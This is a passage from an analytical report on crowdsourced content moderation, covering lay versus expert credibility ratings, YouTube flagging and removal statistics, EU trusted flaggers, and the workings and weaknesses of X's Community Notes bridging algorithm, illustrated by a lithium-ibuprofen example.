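Resnick and colleagues found that searching helped. In one version of their task, raters had to submit a link to the best evidence they could find before judging the article. A group of about 15 of these raters predicted a journalist's ratings as well as three other journalists did. In another version, raters reviewed links that earlier raters had found. Single raters did about as well this way, but large groups did worse than groups whose members had searched for themselves. Resnick and colleagues suggest that looking at the same links led raters to make some of the same errors.

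*COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube* also reports a benefit from searching. Its 104 participants gave misleading videos an average credibility score of 2.2 after watching them and 1.9 after searching online.

Part of the conflict may come from differences in what the studies measured. Aslett and colleagues counted how many people believed a false article, while Resnick and colleagues tested whether a crowd's ratings rose and fell with those of journalists. In Aslett's fifth experiment, searching increased belief in false articles by 10.7 points and in true ones by 15 points. Crowd ratings could therefore separate true articles from false ones slightly better, even though more people believed the false ones. If a platform labels a post only when a fixed share of raters call it false, searching could still cause the platform to miss more false posts.

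This explanation doesn't fit all of Aslett's results. In the second experiment, searching increased belief in false articles by 7.1 points and in true ones by only 2.1. People may be reluctant to revise a verdict they have just given, and Resnick's raters judged each article only once. Resnick's searchers may also have been unusually diligent, because more people dropped out or failed the qualification test when the task required research. Professional fact-checkers often disagreed about Aslett's false articles, so that label is open to some dispute. When the researchers kept only articles whose verdict would stay the same if one fact-checker changed their mind, the effect was in the same direction but was no longer statistically significant in two of four experiments.

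### Climate articles and medical claims

Few of these news stories required much technical knowledge. Bhuiyan, Zhang and colleagues (2020) came closer to specialized material in *Investigating Differences in Crowdsourced News Credibility Assessment*, which used 50 popular articles on climate and the environment. The lay raters were 49 students from journalism and media schools and 26 freelancers from the hiring site Upwork. The experts were three climate scientists and three journalists who were not science reporters. Everyone read all 50 articles and rated their credibility from 1 to 5.

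The average rating from 15 laypeople had a correlation of about 0.87 with the journalists' average, but only about 0.72 with the scientists'. Increasing the crowd to 25 didn't raise its correlation with the scientists, so random error probably wasn't what limited it. The scientists agreed with each other somewhat less than the journalists did, which lowers the correlation a crowd can reach with them, but this difference looks too small to explain most of the gap between the two correlations.

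The experts' written explanations suggest a reason. Scientists paid more attention to the evidence in an article and the accuracy of its claims, while journalists put more weight on the publisher's reputation. Laypeople can judge a newspaper's reputation more easily than a claim about ocean temperatures. Allen's raters also agreed slightly more with fact-checkers when they could see the publisher's name.

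With a correlation of 0.72, the crowd predicted the scientists' ratings about as well as another scientist would have. When Bhuiyan and colleagues compared each scientist with the other two, the correlations were between 0.62 and 0.72. With only three scientists, one person's habits can make a large difference, and the lowest correlation belonged to the scientist with a background in social science and environmental studies.

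*What Makes Medical Claims (Un)Verifiable?* (Wührl, Menchaca Resendiz and colleagues, 2024) compared nine laypeople, all computational linguistics students, with ten people who had a background in medicine or biomedicine. Both groups checked the same ten claims from tweets by searching PubMed, a database of biomedical research. They decided whether the evidence supported or refuted each claim, fully or in part, and marked the claim unverifiable if they found no evidence.

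Training didn't make the raters agree more with each other. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they agree perfectly, was 0.24 for the students and 0.22 for the trained group. But trained people can disagree for good reasons, as the psychiatrists who rated AI answers did, and a group can agree on a wrong answer. The two groups' majority verdicts matched on eight of the ten claims. On the other two, the trained group found supporting evidence and the students found none.

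The sample is tiny and, more seriously, neither group's majority refuted a single claim, so the experiment can't show whether laypeople miss dangerous medical falsehoods that trained people would catch. The students also worked on site while the trained group worked anonymously online, which may have affected how carefully each group searched. However, pairs of students who reached opposite verdicts were more likely to have relied on the same research paper, which suggests that training matters. Wührl and colleagues suspect that interpreting such papers correctly takes biomedical knowledge.

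The researchers had also done some of the hardest work for the raters by extracting a single claim from each tweet. In the main part of the project, two annotators without formal medical training checked 1,448 claims, starting from a ready-made search for the medical terms in each. They reached a verdict on 1,001, and the ready-made search was enough for 757 of those. The lithium post never states that the two drugs are safe together, so it contains no such claim to extract.

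These differences between tasks probably explain much of the disagreement between the studies. Laypeople can often spot an implausible headline or a dubious publisher, and research helps them if they know what to search for and reliable sources have covered the topic. They find fewer clues in technical claims and have a harder time working out what to search for.

A crowd's score also depends on whose judgments it is compared with. In Bhuiyan's study, the same crowd ratings matched journalists' judgments considerably better than scientists'. General fact-checkers might also miss the danger in the lithium post, and a crowd that missed it would then be scored as correct.

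## What do user flags catch, and what do they miss?

People who flag posts, unlike the raters in those experiments, have to notice a problem on their own and make the effort to report it.

### From noticing a problem to a decision

Any logged-in YouTube user can report a video by picking a reason from a list, and can add a comment or mark a moment in the video. According to Google's *Transparency Report*, trained reviewers then check the video against all of YouTube's rules, whichever reason the user picked. They remove it, restrict it by age or leave it up.

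Suppose the lithium tips came as a video and a pharmacist wanted to report it. The available reasons include "spam or misleading" and "harmful dangerous acts," and neither clearly fits. Choosing the wrong one does little damage, because reviewers check every rule anyway. The comment matters more because it can give the reviewer something specific to look up, such as the fact that ibuprofen can raise lithium to toxic levels. With only a category, the reviewer sees the same friendly tips as everyone else and may close the report without passing it to a specialist.

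A single report can be enough to bring a post to a reviewer, so a pharmacist who sees a problem with it doesn't need a majority to agree. People who see nothing wrong don't report it.

How many reports arrive depends on two shares. Let *a* be the share of viewers who recognize the harm and *b* the share of those people who report it. With 10,000 viewers, the expected number of flags is

$$10{,}000 \times a \times b$$

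Suppose 10,000 people view a post containing an obvious harm, such as a threat. If 60% of them recognize the harm and 5% of those report it, the post receives 300 flags. If the harm takes specialized knowledge to recognize and only 0.5% of viewers recognize it, the same reporting rate produces two or three flags.

Two or three reports may be enough. If viewers act independently, the chance that at least one of the 10,000 reports the specialized harm is about 92%. With 1,000 viewers, it falls to 22%. The first report of the specialized harm also comes much later, after an average of 4,000 people have seen it, compared with 33 for the threat.

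User flags can catch a harm that few people recognize, but only if a reviewer looks at posts with very few flags. If the queue ranks posts by number of flags, a post with 300 goes to the top, and reviewers with a heavy workload may never reach a post with two.

Reviewing every post with a couple of flags takes a lot of work, because people also flag harmless posts. Suppose each post with 10,000 viewers attracts one mistaken flag on average, and one post in a thousand contains a specialized harm. Leaving obvious harms aside, if a reviewer opened every post with at least two flags, about one in 300 would contain a specialized harm, and the reviewer would still have to recognize it.

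The example also shows the difference between lacking the knowledge to recognize a harm and not bothering to report it. A simpler report button might double the share of viewers who report a harm they recognize, from 5% to 10%. The threat would then get 300 more flags, but the specialized harm would get only two or three more. Even if every viewer who recognized the specialized harm reported it, it would get only 50 flags.

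Ranking posts by number of reports also makes manipulation easier, since 50 coordinated accounts can push a harmless post above a dangerous one. *There is literally zero funding* (Sekwenz, Beadle and Parkin, 2026) cites earlier research on people who use reports to silence marginalized groups.

### What YouTube removes, and who spots it first

YouTube removed about 11 million videos between April and June 2026. IANS's *Content removal requests from Indian agencies, courts to Google jump 61 pc* (2026) reports that automated systems flagged 98.6% of them first. People spotted the remaining videos first, roughly 150,000 in all. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement*, as of March 2025, gives a fuller breakdown for an earlier quarter.

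| Who or what detected the video first | Videos removed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Automated systems | 9,126,392 | 96.5% |
| Users | 266,797 | 2.8% |
| Organizations | 63,797 | 0.7% |
| Government agencies | 1 | under 0.1% |

YouTube removed 55% of these videos before anyone had watched them and another 25% after ten views or fewer. Users had little or no chance to report those videos, so the 2.8% doesn't show that users are bad at noticing problems. About 1.9 million of the removed videos had more than ten views, and users were the first to detect at most 14% of them.

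TikTok's figures are similar. It removed 188.3 million videos worldwide between April and June 2026, 99.5% of them before any user reported them, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). It also restored about 6.3 million videos after successful appeals, so software that removes videos before users report them can make mistakes on a large scale.

Users send far more flags than these removals suggest. In one reporting period, users gave "spam or misleading" as the reason for 29.4 million flags on YouTube. Google reports that these were 32.6% of all flags, which implies a total of about 90 million. Dividing that by the 266,797 removed videos that users detected first gives more than 300 flags per removal.

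That ratio gives an idea of how much reviewers have to sort through, and of how easily they could overlook two or three flags about a drug interaction. It isn't a rate of false alarms, because the two figures may come from different quarters, hundreds of people can flag the same video, and a removal counts as automated if software flagged the video first, even when users reported it too.

In the earlier quarter, 0.7% of removals were for misinformation, compared with 54% for child safety. These figures don't show whether little misleading content broke YouTube's rules or whether viewers, software and reviewers seldom recognized it.

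### Harms that nobody reports

Suppose a platform hosts 1,000 videos with dangerous advice about combining medicines. Software misses them all, users flag 30, and reviewers remove those 30. The platform can truthfully say that it acted on every flag about such advice. It could say the same if only 30 such videos had existed, but then it would have removed 100% of them instead of 3%.

To tell the two cases apart, the platform needs to know how many harmful videos it didn't remove. It could ask pharmacists, rather than general reviewers, to check a random sample of all its videos about medicines, flagged or not.

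The harms people report are unlikely to be a random sample. Jalbert and Wack (2026) found that lay participants preferred to moderate implausible content. People recognize a claim as implausible when it conflicts with something they already know. The lithium tips sound sensible to almost everyone, so people with this preference would tend to overlook them. However, people may not report the same content while scrolling that they say they want moderated, since reporting takes some effort.

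In 2025, Meta began to rely more on users to report less severe violations. Platformer's *How Meta's take on Community Notes misses the mark* describes how the company, frustrated by its automated systems' error rates, decided to stop scanning most new posts for violations. It kept automated systems and human moderators for the harms it considered most severe, such as terrorism.

Relying on user flags may work fairly well for insults and other violations that most readers recognize, and it should reduce the number of harmless posts that software removes by mistake. It is riskier when a harm is serious but hard to recognize. Bad advice about a common painkiller seems minor next to terrorism, but it can put someone in the hospital. It's unclear how many specialized harms Meta's earlier scanning caught, but any it did catch would now go undetected until a user recognized them.

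### Giving priority to people who know the field

A platform can give more weight to flags from people with relevant expertise instead of just counting flags. YouTube does this through its Priority Flagger program, which is open to government agencies and non-governmental organizations. It looks for organizations with expertise in at least one area of its rules and a record of frequent, accurate flags. Members attend a training session and get faster reviews, but reviewers apply the same rules to their flags as to anyone else's.

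Google says it prioritizes members' flags because they have a "higher action rate" than the average user's, meaning that a larger share of them lead to action, but it doesn't give the rate. Expertise may partly explain the difference, but members also learn YouTube's rules and have less reason to flag a video just because they dislike it. All four of Google's examples of their flags concern the abuse or humiliation of minors, most of which an untrained viewer would recognize too. The rate also leaves out harmful videos that members never came across.

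A pharmacist acting alone can't join the program because members must be organizations, and YouTube can drop those that don't take part regularly. The pharmacist's flag therefore goes into the general queue with the other 90 million flags.

In the European Union, the Digital Services Act (DSA), a law on how online platforms handle illegal content, creates a formal version of this role. Article 22 calls these organizations trusted flaggers. National regulators award the status for a particular area of expertise, and, as Sekwenz and colleagues explain, an applicant has to show three things:

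- competence in identifying illegal content of that kind
- independence from online platforms
- diligent, accurate and objective reporting

Regulators can suspend or revoke an organization's status if its notices are inaccurate or poorly supported. One organization told Sekwenz and colleagues that its application took six or seven months and more than 200 hours of work.

In return, platforms must prioritize notices that trusted flaggers submit within their area of expertise and decide on them "without undue delay" (summarized in Radel-Cormann, 2026, *Publication of a study on trusted flaggers and Commission's draft guidelines*). Platforms still decide whether the content is illegal.

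The number of trusted flaggers grew from 46 in the fall of 2025, when Sekwenz and colleagues recruited participants, to 90 across 22 member states by November 6, 2026, according to Jahangir (2026), in *EU Border Agency Frontex Tests the Limits of Europe's Trusted Flagger Rules*. They include child protection hotlines, consumer organizations, copyright holders and a few financial supervisors that report scams. Expertise can help with scams because a financial supervisor knows which firms it has authorized, while a viewer may see only a professional-looking advertisement.

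Trusted flaggers can use their status only to report illegal content. The lithium tips are probably legal, so even a hospital pharmacy with that status might have no grounds for a notice under Article 22. YouTube's program, by contrast, covers only violations of YouTube's own rules.

Reports from individual trusted flaggers show how platforms respond. e-Enfance, a French association that runs a helpline for young people, made 1,946 requests as a trusted flagger in 2025. e-Enfance's *Transparency Report 2025* (2026) gives these results for five large platforms:

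| Platform | Notices | Removals | Removal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 1,021 | 845 | 83% |
| Instagram | 326 | 181 | 56% |
| Snapchat | 227 | 97 | 43% |
| X | 65 | 15 | 23% |
| YouTube | 52 | 18 | 35% |

Another French trusted flagger had much more success. Platforms removed 97% of the 29,640 items it reported in 2025, and 99.88% of those involving child protection, according to Better Internet for Kids' *Point de Contact transparency report 2025*.

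The type of content probably explains part of the difference. A reviewer can usually recognize sexual abuse of a child from the image itself, but many of e-Enfance's cases depend on facts that the post doesn't contain. For example, it sent 321 notices about accounts that publish girls' and women's photos or private information to humiliate them. An ordinary-looking photo may give no sign that the girl in it never agreed to its publication. The informed minority here is the girl and perhaps her friends, rather than people with training. Psychologists and lawyers at e-Enfance then work out the context and the legal grounds, which takes them 60 to 75 minutes per report on average.

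The removal rates don't show who was right when a platform left something up. X responded to all of e-Enfance's notices but removed less than a quarter of the content. Its reviewers may have missed the context or had good reasons to disagree. Some platforms blocked content only in France or issued a warning instead of removing it. The figures for X and YouTube are also based on only 65 and 52 notices, respectively.

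Trusted flaggers' notices are supposed to get priority, but they don't always get it in practice. e-Enfance found that Twitch, Temu and several other services had only a general form or email address that didn't mention trusted flaggers, so these services might treat an expert's notice like any other report.

Many trusted flaggers also have more work than they can easily handle. The seven organizations that Sekwenz and colleagues interviewed described a growing workload with no increase in resources. The sample is small, and the researchers didn't interview platforms or regulators. But if each notice takes an hour of skilled work, it's hard to see how a few dozen organizations could search whole platforms for harms nobody has reported to them.

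### Who should have a faster route?

Funding trusted flaggers is difficult partly because they also have to stay independent. Brandstätter (2025), in *EU guidance on Digital Services Act 'trusted flaggers'*, identifies this tension as a central problem for the scheme. The law requires independence from platforms, which makes taking money from them awkward. Government money raises a different worry, that officials could use the scheme to remove speech they dislike.

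The digital rights groups EFF and ARTICLE 19 argue that police forces should generally not be trusted flaggers, because platforms may treat their notices as orders (York, 2026, *EFF and ARTICLE 19 Submission to the European Commission*). Legal scholars cited by Sekwenz and colleagues call this risk "censorship-by-proxy."

The European Commission's draft guidelines on trusted flaggers address some of these concerns. *Commission seeks feedback on draft trusted flaggers guidelines* (2026) stresses that platforms remain responsible for checking whether content is illegal. It also points to annual public reports and to procedures for withdrawing trusted flagger status from organizations that misuse it. The draft recommends that authorities that can order removals shouldn't be trusted flaggers.

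In October 2026, the Commission proposed that Frontex, the EU's border agency, seek trusted flagger status to report content such as smugglers' advertisements. Jahangir explains that Frontex could also ask national authorities to order removals or demand information about users. *European Commission Plan to Give Frontex Trusted Flagger Status Is A Threat* (Gullo, 2026) reports that EFF and 27 other organizations want the Commission to withdraw the plan. They expect platforms to treat the agency's notices as "proxy takedown orders." The Commission replies that its proposal respects the difference between a notice and an order.

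The critics question whether platforms would feel free to refuse Frontex's requests. The dispute has little to do with Frontex's ability to recognize a smuggler's advertisement, which is probably better than most users'. e-Enfance's experience supports the Commission to some extent, since X, YouTube and Snapchat left up more than half of the content it reported. But e-Enfance is an association that runs a helpline, and a platform might find it harder to refuse an EU agency that can ask national authorities for a binding order.

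## What does a bridging algorithm measure?

Community Notes on X has no equivalent of a trusted flagger. If a pharmacist writes a note about the lithium post, a bridging algorithm decides whether X shows it. The algorithm favors notes approved by people who usually disagree with each other. Such approval is good evidence that a note isn't one-sided, but weaker evidence that it is correct.

### From proposal to display

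Contributors to Community Notes need a confirmed phone number, at least six months of activity on X and a history of following its rules, according to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes* (2026). They write notes on posts they find misleading and rate each other's notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful.

A new note starts with the status "Needs More Ratings," and X recalculates its score every hour. A note that passes stays in a preview for a short time and then appears under the post (Laprevotte, *Needs More Ratings*, 2026). It can disappear again if later ratings lower its score (*Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, 2026). X locks the note's status two weeks after it was written.

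### The scoring model

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the original scoring model, and X still uses it as the core of the system. A helpful rating counts as 1, a somewhat helpful one as 0.5 and an unhelpful one as 0. The model predicts the rating that rater *u* will give note *n*:

$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

- *μ* is the global mean, the general tendency of raters to find notes helpful.
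- *i*<sub>u</sub> is the rater intercept, which is higher for lenient raters.
- *i*<sub>n</sub> is the note intercept, the approval a note gets beyond what the other terms explain.
- *f*<sub>u</sub> and *f*<sub>n</sub> are the rater factor and the note factor, which place the rater and the note on a single axis of viewpoint. Their product raises the prediction if both are on the same side of zero and lowers it if they are on opposite sides.

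The algorithm estimates all of these numbers from the ratings alone, without information about anyone's politics. People who rate notes similarly get similar factors. The resulting axis is still largely political. *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2026) compared it with measures of ideology in 13 countries and found that it lined up with the left-right divide.

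To find the best values, the algorithm minimizes this quantity over all the ratings:

$$\sum (r_{un} - \hat{r}_{un})^2 + \lambda_f(f_n^2 + f_u^2) + \lambda_i(i_n^2 + i_u^2 + \mu^2)$$

The sum at the start is the prediction error. The remaining terms are penalties that pull every number toward zero unless the ratings justify a larger value. Wojcik and colleagues set the intercept penalty *λ*<sub>i</sub> to 0.15 and the factor penalty *λ*<sub>f</sub> to 0.03, so explaining a rating by viewpoint adds a much smaller penalty than explaining it by the quality of the note. They chose these values because they considered showing a bad note worse than missing a good one.

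As a simplified example, suppose raters in camp A have a factor of +1, raters in camp B have a factor of −1, and the model predicts a rating of 0.42 from each of them before it takes the note into account. That prediction is the sum of a global mean of 0.17 and a rater intercept of 0.25. Both figures come from *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which obtained the global mean by running the algorithm on X's full data and assumed the average rater intercept for its simulations. Laprevotte calculates that the penalty on the note intercept works as if every note started with about nine extra ratings that exactly match the predicted rating.

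The note intercept measures approval across camps. If 100 raters from camp A all find a note helpful, the model attributes most of their approval to viewpoint, giving the note a factor of 0.48 and an intercept of only 0.10. If 50 raters from each camp find it helpful, the intercept is 0.53. Viewpoint can't explain this result because any note factor that raised the prediction for one camp would lower it for the other.

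In the 2022 version, X showed a note if its intercept was at least 0.40 and labeled it "not helpful" at −0.08 or below. Laprevotte gives the same 0.40 threshold for the main model in 2026. The note factor must also lie between −0.5 and 0.5, and helpful ratings must outnumber unhelpful ones by a minimum margin.

X has since added other scoring models. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) lists Expansion, Topic and Group models and a Gaussian scorer, and reports that each still represents viewpoint as a single number. Even the Topic models place raters on an axis of viewpoint and don't account for their expertise.

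### Two camps and three notes

Now suppose that one person in ten in each camp knows some pharmacology, and that 50 people from each camp rate three notes:

- A partisan note about a voter ID law, which everyone in camp A likes and everyone in camp B dislikes.
- A mistaken note under a doctor's correct warning about lithium and ibuprofen. It assures readers that a painkiller sold in supermarkets is safe with any prescription. Everyone who doesn't know the pharmacology finds it helpful.
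- The pharmacist's correct note under the lithium post. Only the people who know the pharmacology find it helpful, and the others think it is alarmist.

With equal camps and 100 ratings, the note intercept is

$$i_n = (h - 0.42) \times \frac{100}{109}$$

where *h* is the share of ratings that are helpful.

| Note | Helpful ratings, camp A | Helpful ratings, camp B | Note factor | Note intercept | Shown? |
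|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan | 50 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0.49 | 0.07 | No |
| Mistaken | 45 of 50 | 45 of 50 | 0 | 0.44 | Yes |
| Pharmacist's | 5 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 0 | −0.29 | No |

The algorithm handles the partisan note as its designers intended, but it gives the mistaken note the same passing score as a correct note that 90% of each camp liked. The pharmacist's note scores lowest, and a rude note without sources would get the same scores if only five people in each camp liked it.

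The result depends heavily on what people do when they don't understand a note. If the 90 uninformed raters had skipped the pharmacist's note, it would have ten ratings, all helpful, and an intercept of 0.31. It would still need more ratings, but 20 unanimous ones would bring it to 0.40. So a small informed minority can get a note published if everyone else abstains, though it takes longer. But people who wrongly think they understand the note have no reason to abstain.

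The model has an axis for viewpoint but none for knowledge of the subject, and adding one wouldn't be enough. If a second axis happened to separate people who know pharmacology from people who don't, the model would attribute the informed raters' approval to their position on that axis, just as it attributes camp A's approval of the partisan note to viewpoint, and the intercept would stay low. Bridging rewards agreement between the two ends of an axis, but on a question of pharmacology, the informed raters' votes should count for more.

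Meta's system, which began with X's algorithm, doesn't measure this kind of knowledge either. Meta's *Community Notes PAO Request* (2025) describes a score that combines separate measures of "helpfulness" and "consensus." The helpfulness measure counts helpful ratings from contributors who have rated a minimum number of notes. Contributors can reach that minimum without knowing anything about the subject of the notes.

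X also filters out some raters, which could remove people who know more than the rest. The 2022 version ignored raters if fewer than 66% of certain early ratings matched the algorithm's provisional label for the note. Truong and colleagues described a similar two-thirds rule in 2025. A pharmacist who agrees with the outcome on ordinary notes but disagrees on specialized ones would match it 80% of the time if a fifth of the notes were specialized, and the algorithm would keep the pharmacist's ratings. If half the notes were specialized, the match would fall to 50% and the algorithm would drop those ratings.

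Writing notes was also risky for the pharmacist. Under the 2022 rules, contributors whose notes had received enough ratings needed at least five "helpful" notes for every "not helpful" one, or the ratings they gave other notes stopped counting. In the example, the pharmacist's correct note falls below −0.08 and counts as "not helpful", so the pharmacist would need five "helpful" notes to offset it.

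### How many good notes does the algorithm miss?

A correct note can fail for reasons other than raters' lack of knowledge. Truong and colleagues simulated raters and notes so that they would know the true quality of every note, which nobody knows for real notes. Most of their simulated datasets had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.8 million ratings. Each note had a true helpfulness and a position on the viewpoint axis, and each rater had a leniency and a position on the same axis. They adjusted the simulation to match the mix of ratings in X's data (59.6% helpful) and the number of ratings that real notes receive. Then they ran X's public code from June 2025 and compared its decisions with the ones it should have made.

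In a small test where all 2,000 raters rated all 2,000 notes, the algorithm left only 1.3% of helpful notes unpublished. When the ratings had realistic gaps, it left 30% to 40% unpublished, even when raters were honest and had no strong biases. It left more than 80% unpublished when raters varied greatly in leniency. The small test also had less variation in note quality, but the comparison suggests that too few ratings can keep good notes unpublished even if everyone can recognize them, so an unpublished medical note is weak evidence that raters misunderstood it.

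The algorithm published some notes it should have rejected, though many were close to the threshold. When there was no bias or manipulation, the notes it published were on average only about 1% less helpful than the ones it should have published. When notes were highly polarized, it should have rejected almost 80% of those it published.

Truong and colleagues then added saboteurs, who rated honestly until they came to a note good enough to publish and then swapped "helpful" and "not helpful." When about 12% of raters did this consistently, the algorithm published no helpful notes. Saboteurs who targeted only one side's notes had to make up about 20% of raters to suppress all of those notes, and the other side's notes were unaffected. With polarization and selective rating, saboteurs could suppress 90% of the targeted notes while making up as little as 5% of raters. The filter removed most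 saboteurs when they were few, but stopped working once there were enough of them to shift the consensus used to evaluate raters.

These saboteurs were unusually capable because they always knew which notes deserved publication. The simulation also used code from before X introduced the Gaussian scorer, so the percentages may not apply to the current system.

Some Telegram channels organize campaigns to rate notes as unhelpful. Columbia Journalism Review reports that one channel, Shadow of Ezra, asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to do this to a note refuting a claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and methamphetamine. The note had earned "helpful" status in about three hours and lost it after about 24. The timing suggests that the campaign worked, although other contributors may have changed the result. The Tow Center, a journalism research center, found at least twenty other such appeals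 from that channel and a second one.

The simulation is too optimistic about specialized harms because it assumes that every honest rater knows enough to judge a note. Apart from random noise, its honest raters differ only in leniency and viewpoint, and all of them respond to a note's true helpfulness. But a layperson who honestly rejects the pharmacist's note gives the same rating as a saboteur, and most raters may make that mistake on such a note. The 12% threshold doesn't carry over directly, because laypeople would make this mistake only on certain subjects.

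### A second axis of disagreement

Raters may also reject a medical note because they distrust its sources. To test whether one axis of viewpoint is enough, Andreou and Sirivianos refit the model to 212.9 million ratings of 2.33 million notes and compared versions with different numbers of axes on ratings left out of the fit. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical prediction error was 0.377 with no axis and 0.309 with one. A second axis lowered it to 0.290, and a third only to 0.289. Wojcik and colleagues had found only a small gain from a second axis in 2022, when they had far less data.

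Andreou and Sirivianos interpret the second axis as trust in institutions, since notes about COVID and Ukraine lie furthest out on it. When they estimated raters' positions without any notes on these two topics, the positions still helped predict how the same people rated COVID and Ukraine notes, and the second axis helped more than the first for both topics. So raters seem to differ in some general way that applies across subjects. Andreou and Sirivianos caution that this dimension may not be the one they call institutional trust. They did not directly measure raters' trust or knowledge, so part of the axis could reflect knowledge.

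A note's position on the second axis is closely related to whether X publishes it. Among notes that caused little political division and had at least 100 ratings, X published 71.5% of the fifth nearest the middle of the axis and 11.7% of the fifth furthest from it. But adding the axis to the model wouldn't by itself get the outlying notes published, because their intercepts are also low in the two-axis version. Some may be less helpful. X would have to decide whether to require agreement on both axes, which is stricter than the present rule, or on either one, which is more lenient.

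A rating alone doesn't show whether someone rejected the pharmacist's note because they distrust the drug regulator it cites or because they have never heard of the interaction.

Small language communities have a simpler problem, which is a shortage of ratings. Notes in Greek script had a median of 19 ratings, compared with 37 for all notes, and X published 7.8% of them, compared with 10.9% overall. When Andreou and Sirivianos adjusted for the number of ratings, the Greek publication rate rose to 11.7%. Of the ten language groups they examined, only Hindi remained below the overall rate after the adjustment. They recommend recruiting more raters in these languages rather than lowering the threshold, which could make it easier for a small organized group to take over.

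Few people can judge specialized notes or notes written in Greek. However, someone who can't read Greek will usually leave a Greek note alone, while someone who knows no pharmacology can still read the pharmacist's note and vote against it. Recruiting more raters from the general public would help only with the shortage of ratings on Greek notes.

### Publishing by precedent

Laprevotte tried to reduce the number of ratings that a good note needs. Among 529,847 unpublished notes that met the main model's other conditions, about a third would have reached 0.40 if they had received enough further ratings like the ones they already had. Of the notes in this group that were at least 180 days old, 44% received no ratings from raters whose votes counted after the notes' first day.

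The penalty on the note intercept also means that a new rating moves a note further from the threshold unless it is at least 0.40 above the model's prediction for that rater. If the model predicts 0.7 for a lenient rater, even a "helpful" rating, which scores 1, is only 0.3 above the prediction and counts against the note.

Laprevotte proposes to compare each new note with notes that X has already published. The rule summarizes the ratings of a note in eight numbers, four for each side of the viewpoint axis: the strength of support, the strength of opposition, the number of raters, and the number of raters far from the center. It publishes the note if all of the following hold:

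- The note does at least as well on all eight numbers as five or more notes that X published earlier.
- No note that X rated unhelpful does at least as well as the new one on all eight.
- Its total support reaches a minimum, equal to about eight typical ratings.
- It would still meet these conditions after one more strongly negative rating from either side.

Laprevotte tested the rule on 857,256 notes from November 2025 to August 2026. The rule published 105,019 of them and X published 91,670, including 69,074 that both published. The rule published those shared notes faster, by a median of 0.9 hours.

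X sometimes asks randomly chosen users to rate notes, which gives a check on quality that doesn't depend on who happened to see the post. Their ratings were favorable 85.8% of the time for notes that only the new rule published, 86.5% for notes that only X published, and 90.8% for all of X's published notes. The new rule made notes harder to suppress, since one established account could block 5.6% of the notes it targeted, compared with 24.4% under X's rule. But it also made notes easier to promote, since five accounts could push through 17.7% of their targets, compared with 4.0%.

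In November 2025, X introduced its own method for publishing notes with fewer ratings. This method, the Gaussian scorer, is a second model that evaluates notes after the main one. Laprevotte also tested a more lenient reconstruction of this scorer. The notes that only this version added scored about two percentage points higher with the randomly chosen raters than those that only the precedent rule added.

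These methods could help the pharmacist's note if uninformed raters skip it, because a dozen favorable ratings from both camps might then be enough. They could also get the mistaken note published sooner. The precedent rule compares rating patterns regardless of topic, so a note on a fake photograph can serve as the precedent for one on drug interactions. The quality check relies on randomly chosen users, who are mostly laypeople and would probably approve of the mistaken note too.

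### The case for requiring agreement

X's designers had good reasons to require agreement across camps. Baxter, Coleman and colleagues, in *The Making of Community Notes*, recall that many people didn't want a technology or media company to decide what was misleading. At first, a note in the pilot needed 84% helpful ratings, but a vote count is easy to manipulate when the data and code are public. The designers tested several kinds of algorithm, and bridging did best.

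Surveys of Twitter users support this choice. In December 2021, Wojcik and colleagues showed some people a misleading tweet alone and others the same tweet with a note. Notes selected by bridging made people 41% less likely to agree with the tweet, compared with 22% for notes selected by the 84% rule. Republicans rated the bridging notes about ten percentage points more helpful than notes from the comparison methods, and Democrats about three points. In a larger survey in April 2022, bridging notes reduced agreement by about 26%, with no significant difference between the parties.

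The surveys measured whether a note changed people's minds. They couldn't show whether the note was right, since a false note that people believed would have had the same effect. Wojcik and colleagues acknowledge that large groups of people might find a misleading note helpful because it fits what they already believe.

Baxter argues that people who have often disagreed tend to approve the same note only if it is very accurate. This is plausible for political claims, because each camp has a motive to look for the other's mistakes. Neither camp has that motive when a note is about drug interactions, and few people in either could find a mistake. Baxter says that bridging almost works better on polarizing topics, and that where everyone agrees, people will accept a note even if its source "isn't quite as good."

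Coleman questions the point of showing a correct note that won't inform people, since a note that seems unfair could reduce trust in the whole program. This objection partly applies to the pharmacist's note, because most readers might dismiss it, as most raters did. But readers who take lithium have more reason to look into it than a passing rater, and the warning matters most to them. The argument also gives no reason to withhold the mistaken note, which readers would find persuasive, and their trust in Community Notes could increase the harm it does.

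The designers considered using expertise, and early versions of the program showed contributors' names partly so that their credentials could support their notes. Contributors were uncomfortable having their names on a note about a president's tweet, so the team made them anonymous. Coleman concluded that a note should stand on its own and give readers the sources they need.

For the lithium post, this may be enough, because raters can check a plain warning in the drug's leaflet without knowing any pharmacology. If a source takes training to interpret, raters without that training can confirm that it exists but not that it supports the note.

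## How well do crowd notes handle medical claims?

Most medical notes X publishes seem accurate, though a fair number cite sources that don't fully support them. But X publishes notes on only a small share of misleading medical posts, and plausible claims that look hard to check get the fewest notes.

### Notes on COVID-19 vaccines

John Ayers and colleagues studied X's notes on COVID-19 vaccines and published the results in the medical journal JAMA in 2024. They searched 45,783 notes from the year to December 12, 2023, and found 657 about COVID-19 vaccination, according to UC San Diego's *Study Finds X's (Formerly Twitter's) Community Notes Provide Accurate, Credible Answers*. CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say* reports that reviewers, including an infectious disease doctor and a virologist, graded a random sample of 205.

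The reviewers judged 200 of the 205 sampled notes (97.5%) entirely accurate, four partly accurate because they addressed conclusions that scientists still debate, and one inaccurate. About half (49%) cited highly credible sources such as peer-reviewed studies, 44% cited moderately credible ones such as major news outlets or fact-checkers, and 7% cited low-credibility ones such as blogs and tabloids.

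So raters seem to approve few false notes about vaccines. Mistakes like the one in the earlier example, where they approved a note that called a supermarket painkiller safe with any prescription, look rare here. But with a sample of only 205 notes, the true rate of inaccurate notes could be nearly 3%.

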